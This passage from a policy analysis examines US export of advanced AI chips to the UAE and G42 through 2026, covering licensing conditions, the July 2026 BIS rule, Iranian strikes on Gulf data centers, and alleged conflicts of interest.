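G42 has responded by piloting a system that uses cryptography to track each job on its clusters, so that American officials can see in real time who is using the chips, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. If it works, it would be far more useful than counting server racks. But it is still a pilot, and G42, the company under suspicion, is building it. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, welcomed it as "a voluntary framework", so G42 could presumably stop using it.

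John Moolenaar had asked for firmer rules on all of this in June 2025. His letter to Lutnick, from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), praised the agreement and then listed what he thought it needed:

- Chipmakers should be able to tell which city or state each advanced chip is in, and report any that go to China.
- Chinese companies and citizens should have no physical or remote access to the data centers.
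- Developers should train frontier models only in the United States and keep the trained parameters under American control.
- No hyperscaler should keep more than 49 percent of its advanced computing power abroad, and no country without a US defense treaty should host more than 10 percent of the world's frontier training capacity.
- The agreement should limit total computing power rather than the number of chips, since each generation is more powerful than the last.

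Location reporting would fill much of the gap left by rack counts, because it tracks each chip rather than the cabinet that holds it. The ban on remote access would have settled the question that Kratsios left to the operators. Moolenaar also wanted to stop Emirati funds from investing in Chinese AI and chip companies. G42 had sold its Chinese holdings, but its break with China was less complete than it sounded. According to Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*, control of the holdings passed to another investment vehicle under Sheikh Tahnoon.

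### From the promise to the licenses

Some of Trump's own officials shared these doubts. The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* reported that they had at one point planned to approve about 100,000 chips a year for the UAE, and that when the figure rose to 500,000, some felt the United States hadn't got enough in return. Some also thought the May agreement lacked detailed security conditions. In July 2025, officials discussed cutting off G42's direct access to chips, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* (2025).

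BIS issued the first licenses cautiously in October 2025, approving several billion dollars' worth of NVIDIA chips for the UAE but none for G42. This was close to what Lutnick had promised and to Sacks's statement that American cloud companies would own and operate the "vast majority" of the chips.

BIS approved G42's own purchase on 19 November, along with an equal purchase by the Saudi company Humain. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not set them out. BIS was still "engaging with the companies" about the requirements at the time. The statement does not mention an American operator, which Lutnick had made a condition of any sale to an ally five months earlier.

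G42 (2025) gave a more reassuring account of the purchase, saying that the chips would speed up Stargate UAE, which it is building for OpenAI, and support its work with Microsoft and other American companies. Combs reported that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in January 2026 that the chips would serve "top customers in the US such as Microsoft and OpenAI". If so, American companies would be using the chips even though G42 had bought them. But G42 was describing its own plans, and the Commerce Department didn't publicly commit it to them.

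The quantity was modest, about a third of G42's reported yearly quota and equivalent to roughly 80,000 H100s. The AI Diffusion Rule would also have allowed G42 that many by 2027, if G42 had qualified. BIS set the limit in GB300 equivalents instead of a number of chips, which is close to what Moolenaar had asked for. A defender can fairly say the administration was much more careful in its licenses than in its announcements.

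### What the United States gets in return

Defenders also describe the agreement as a trade, in which the UAE gets access to chips in return for matching its own AI infrastructure with investment in the United States. Lutnick told Coons that the UAE would "build data centers in America for an equal amount of chips". By October, officials were describing a dollar of investment for every dollar of chips shipped. The dollar match is probably easier to meet, because building data centers for an equal number of chips would also mean paying for land, buildings and power.

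This matching requirement gave Washington some leverage. BIS issued the October licenses only after the UAE had made concrete plans to invest, and people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that later licenses would depend partly on how those plans went. But the official who confirmed the approvals would not give the value of the chips or the investment.

There is little evidence of money spent. G42 says its supercomputer in New York ranks twentieth in the world, and it lists other sites in California, Minnesota and Texas. The UAE has also pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, but that covers sectors from energy to healthcare. In June 2026, Lutnick and an Emirati official reviewed a progress report that showed the UAE "significantly ahead of its first-year investment targets", according to the UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Deepen Investment in Key Sectors, Building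 on Foundational Partnership* (2026). The embassy didn't say what the targets were or how much had gone into AI.

Even a full account would have to separate new money from investments the UAE would have made anyway. The Abu Dhabi state fund Mubadala has backed the American chipmaker GlobalFoundries for more than 15 years.

Sacks named another benefit at Davos in January 2026, saying that the campus could relieve some of the pressure that data centers were putting on the American power supply. But under the matching requirement, the UAE also funds data centers in the United States. If the country is short of power, these will compete with other data centers for it, unless the UAE pays for new power plants as well. It may be doing some of that, since the embassy says that Emirati energy companies have supported major American power projects.

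Critics objected to moving the load abroad. Warren and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, wrote to Lutnick and Rubio in July 2025 that America's advantage in computing power "should remain at home". Their letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), compared data centers to chip factories. The American share of world chip production had fallen from 37 percent in 1990 to 12 percent, and they feared that foreign subsidies would draw AI infrastructure away in the same way, along with jobs and military advantages. They agreed that the AI Diffusion Rule had been too complicated, but wanted its replacement to encourage companies to keep most of the computing power used to train frontier models in the United States.

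Lutnick had already accepted the principle, telling Coons that more than half of computing power "must be on our shores". One campus is also unlikely to change where most computing power is located. Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation, quoted in The National, estimated that the campus could run up to 2.5 million NVIDIA B200 chips at its full 5 gigawatts. That is a little over a third of the American output that Feith cited for 2026 alone, and the campus will take years to fill. The senators' objection is stronger as a warning about many countries getting similar deals with no overall limit.

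American operators and rack inspections can't protect a data center from missiles. In a Washington Post article quoted by Combs, Christopher Chivvis and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment called it "a major unforced error" to put so many of the chips in another "conflict-prone region".

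## February to December 2026: the Iran war, license-free chips and the charge of conflicts of interest

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran in what Washington called Operation Epic Fury. Iran retaliated against the Gulf states that host American forces, and within a month it had launched thousands of drone and missile strikes at the UAE. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers there and one in Bahrain, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Before the Abu Dhabi campus had opened, the war confirmed critics' warnings about putting chips in a conflict-prone region. But defenders could now also argue that the UAE had shown itself to be a real ally.

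### What the bombing says about China

Sacks used the war to answer the old worry about China. At a technology forum in Washington in March, he said he doubted that Iran would be bombing the UAE's data centers if China were using them, Combs reported. He seems to have meant that Iran would not attack them in that case because it relies on China to buy its oil.

For that to follow, Iranian commanders would have to know who was renting the chips and care more about those customers than about hitting an American company. Neither seems likely. Critics fear hidden use through front companies that even the operator might not recognize, and Iran's armed forces are less able to spot those than Amazon is. Iran would probably have attacked Amazon's buildings whether or not some of the customers were Chinese, so the attacks are almost no evidence either way. The buildings also didn't belong to G42,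 the company that drew most of the suspicion.

A better argument is that the UAE, now under Iranian fire, needs American weapons and intelligence more than it did in 2025, so it has more to lose if Washington catches it helping China. The strikes also show that Iran sees the UAE as being on America's side. This is a reason to trust the UAE's leaders somewhat more, but it doesn't help anyone identify a cloud service's customers.

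### Data centers as targets

*AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that in September AWS, Amazon's cloud division, said it could not restore data held only in one of its three UAE "availability zones" (groups of data centers with their own power and network connections), and that its Bahrain region was effectively offline. Iran had attacked Bahrain again in July, after a ceasefire collapsed. *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had used cruise missiles.

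In April, the Iranian armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE, the campus's first cluster, as a possible target. The video included a map of the site, whose location was not public. Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked during the war.

Customers can protect data by keeping copies in another country, but an operator that loses a hall of chips while they are scarce has to wait in line for replacements.

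The war also weakened the economic case for building in the Gulf, which rested on cheap energy and fast construction. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), a critical analysis in a national security law journal, estimates that connecting a 100-megawatt data center took about 22 months in the UAE before the war and two years in the United States. A six-month wartime delay would put the UAE four months behind. The analysis also assumes that construction costs other than computing equipment rise 10 percent and that war insurance costs 0.5 percent of capital spending a year. For the $30 billion first phase in Abu Dhabi, the insurance would cost $150 million a year. Under these assumptions, a data center in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States.

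That should matter a lot to a hyperscaler choosing between Abu Dhabi and Texas, but less to the Emirati state, which wants an AI industry at home and can accept a lower return to get one.

The officials' first replies were mostly about loyalty and did not explain how a data center would survive another attack. Helberg, of the State Department, said the war made the two governments' joint work on AI "even more meaningful" and praised the UAE's courage. Al Otaiba, the Emirati ambassador, wrote that the $1.4 trillion investment plan would stay on track and that the UAE intended to speed it up. After a joint meeting on 26 March, the State Department promised "continued UAE access to U.S.-origin AI chips, with demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

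Six people familiar with the project told Reuters in September that the UAE was revising the plan for the 5-gigawatt campus. The first gigawatt would go ahead with some added protection, but the rest would probably become a network of sites around the country. Officials were considering underground halls, facilities inside mountains for the most sensitive data, and interceptors and jamming equipment against drones. G42 told Reuters that work was "progressing as planned" and that it kept the details under continuous review.

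Spreading the sites out would limit what Iran could destroy in one attack. It would also make it harder to link all the chips for a single training run, and Sacks's inspector would have to count racks in many more places. Daniel Benaim, a former Biden administration official for the region, called changes to harden infrastructure "vitally necessary".

### The July 2026 rule

While planners were dispersing the campus across separate sites, the US government was removing most of the licensing paperwork for supplying it with chips. The new BIS rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), took effect on 10 July 2026.

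US export law sorts countries into lettered groups. The UAE had been in D:3 and D:4, which restrict exports related to chemical and biological weapons and to missiles. BIS moved it to A:5, a group for favored partners that includes South Korea and many European countries. Because the older chip controls applied to countries in D:4, this move alone could have freed every buyer in the UAE from needing a license. BIS instead kept the license requirement for the UAE and exempted three kinds of approved entity.

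| Approved entity | Advanced AI chips without a license | Military, satellite and other sensitive goods under a special exception | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |

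The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user of the chips are on the list, so G42 can't simply pass them to another Emirati company. State-owned companies and government contractors don't qualify automatically. Others can apply, and the Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. The Defense Department, which normally helps review export licenses, has no stated role in that decision.

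Some controls on Chinese use also remain. The law firm Covington (2026) explains that chips going to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China still need a license, wherever the company operates. Chips also need a license if the exporter knows that they will be used to train a model for a Chinese party and that the model is for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

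That second control does not cover ordinary commercial training. Until July, Washington could regulate such training through conditions on each license. Just Security points out that the conditions limiting Chinese remote access disappeared along with the licenses. From then until BIS's remote-access rule in November, the approved companies' own checks were the main protection against commercial customers from China.

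The loss of those conditions matters more than the saving in paperwork. BIS expected the rule to spare exporters about 50 license applications a year, worth $950 in filing costs. The delays had cost G42 far more than that. But licensing also let Washington set a quantity, demand reports or refuse a sale. The July rule doesn't limit the number of chips an approved entity can buy.

BIS still has an export control officer in the UAE, still licenses most Emirati companies and can let G42's approval lapse. Critics have overstated the change in this respect. Just Security, for example, describes it as "abandoning U.S. oversight of technology transfers". Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's chief executive, argued that the new status would strengthen AI security and disputed commentary he called "inaccurate" (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

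The remaining licenses have an odd legal basis. Covington notes that the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule was still on the books, with no replacement. BIS relied on that rule's worldwide license requirement to keep licensing the most powerful chips for the UAE. The Trump administration had produced special terms for the UAE but no new system for all countries. Just Security expects Saudi Arabia, Israel and other Gulf states to ask for the same terms.

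### Can G42 become an American company?

Lutnick had told the Senate in June 2025 that allies could buy AI chips if an approved American company ran them. The July rule doesn't require that. G42 can receive chips and run them itself, and so can the Emirati armed forces, whose approval has no end date.

Under the rule, G42's and Core42's approvals expire automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. The preamble says that if the two companies "fail to become U.S. companies" by then, they will have to apply again to keep their status. BIS could still approve them again as Emirati companies, or they could go back to applying for licenses.

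The rule doesn't define a "U.S. company". Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* interprets the term as a company headquartered in the United States. Emirati officials have reportedly gone further and promised majority ownership by American investors. In September, Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. Another option was to set up a new entity in the United States. G42 declined to comment, and Bloomberg's sources said it had made no final decision.

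These versions would give Washington quite different amounts of control. A US headquarters would bring G42's management more directly under American law, but Sheikh Tahnoon could still own and chair the company. American majority owners could replace the managers, but the buildings and power supply would remain in Abu Dhabi, and somebody would still have to check the customers. G42 already has American investors, including Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake, and BIS evidently did not think that was enough.

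If the sale happens, the Emirati operator will become an American company, and Lutnick will be able to say that an American company runs the chips. Until then, the July rule contradicts what he told the Senate.

### From keeping out Huawei to rewarding an ally

The official reasons had changed as well. In May 2025, Lutnick spoke of extending the American AI stack, and Sacks of keeping the Gulf away from Huawei. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) starts with the UAE's status as a "Major Defense Partner", which the Biden administration had granted in September 2024, and the UAE's support for Operation Epic Fury. The rule's preamble adds that the UAE is America's largest trading partner in the Middle East, puts Emirati direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion, and credits the UAE with a strong system for controlling sensitive trade. Neither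 document gives competition with China as a reason.

The matching requirement remained in place, and BIS says the UAE reaffirmed it. But Just Security found no new security commitments and no visible concessions on the UAE's relations with China or Russia.

A defender can reasonably answer that the UAE had already given something in return by supporting the United States in a war in which Iranian missiles hit Emirati cities. Alliances depend on such favors, and refusing to trust a partner after such a war would have drawbacks too. According to TNW, the Wall Street Journal reported that Sheikh Tahnoon approached the White House directly after the war began, so the Emiratis seem to have seen the connection as well.

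The UAE's help against Iran is weak evidence of how it will deal with China. It can be a loyal partner against Iran, which has bombed it, and still want good business relations with China. If chips are a reward for that help, Washington also has less reason to ask whether the UAE can keep them secure, a question its own officials spent 2025 arguing about.

### The charge of conflicts of interest

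Critics instead attribute the administration's generosity to Sheikh Tahnoon's dealings with World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that Trump and his sons launched in 2024 with Steve Witkoff, now Trump's Middle East envoy, and Witkoff's sons. Those dealings are the focus of *American National Security for Sale*, a partisan report by Senate Banking Democrats that relies largely on press investigations.

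The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2026 that, four days before Trump's inauguration, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon had agreed to buy 49 percent of World Liberty for $500 million. Trump family entities reportedly received at least $187 million up front, and the Witkoff family at least $31 million. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and its general counsel then joined World Liberty's board.

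In May 2025, World Liberty announced that MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm that Sheikh Tahnoon also controls, would use World Liberty's stablecoin to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for a dollar. The issuer holds the dollars that back the tokens and keeps the interest. At 4 percent, $2 billion earns $80 million a year. Bloomberg estimated the Trump family's share at about $30 million. The AI agreement came two weeks after the announcement.

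The Democrats list ten policy actions that benefited the UAE after the first deal. Some are weak evidence that the UAE bought favorable treatment. The withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule, for example, helped dozens of countries, and the American chip industry had its own reasons to want it. The 2025 licenses also came slowly and in modest amounts, which would be surprising if the UAE had bought influence.

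The July rule's treatment of MGX is harder to explain by general policy. BIS did not put MGX on the approved list, but it wrote that it "intends to favorably review" license applications involving the firm. It named no other company for this treatment and gave no specific reason. Elizabeth Warren called for Lutnick to testify about the rule, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026).

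The administration and the company deny any connection. World Liberty told the Journal that neither Trump nor Witkoff had taken part in the share sale and that the sale had nothing to do with chips. Trump said his sons handled the business and that he had not known about the investment. Helberg told a House hearing in February that the accusation depended on the premise that the UAE had obtained technology it could not otherwise have had. He said that premise was untrue because the United States wants to export AI chips.

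Helberg's reply is convincing about the general policy, since the administration also approved chips for Saudi Arabia's Humain. It is less convincing about G42, which needed a discretionary license. Trump's officials had discussed cutting off the company's direct access only months before BIS granted the license. They could have decided either way for honest reasons, which is why a payment to the president's family is a problem even if it didn't affect the decision.

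Sacks's critics say he could profit from a growing AI industry in general, which is a looser connection to the UAE than the Trump family's. In November 2025, The New York Times counted 708 technology investments that he still held, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. The White House had given him ethics waivers that let him work on AI and cryptocurrency policy while keeping some of his holdings. Sacks dismissed the Times article as a hoax, and his spokeswoman said he had followed the ethics rules.

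The Binance transaction and the sentence about MGX are on the record, while the terms of the World Liberty stake come from press reports. The claim that the money influenced the chip decisions is an inference from timing, secrecy and the size of the sums. TNW notes that no investigation has found improper conduct by any of the parties.

Even if the inference were true, it would not improve Huawei's chips or make a rack easier to steal. But the administration has never published the security terms for G42's chips. It asks the public to trust that officials judged the risks fairly, which is hard to do when G42's chairman has paid the president's family.

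### The campus in late 2026

Little of the disputed computing power is in Abu Dhabi yet. Before the July rule, only a "first batch" of chips had reached G42, according to Just Security, and neither side gave a number. Peng Xiao had said in January that the first deliveries would bring the campus's initial 200 megawatts online, which is 4 percent of the planned 5 gigawatts. On 26 October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still reported that this capacity would start in 2026, and on 17 November a press release in IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi's 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026) described it as "supposed to be live this year".

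OpenAI, the American operator, has signed agreements in Abu Dhabi covering energy, investment and public services, and Gulf funds are reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, according to Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*. Lutnick's promise relied on American operators to watch over the chips for Washington, but an operator that needs Emirati money has more reason to avoid a quarrel with the UAE over a suspicious customer.
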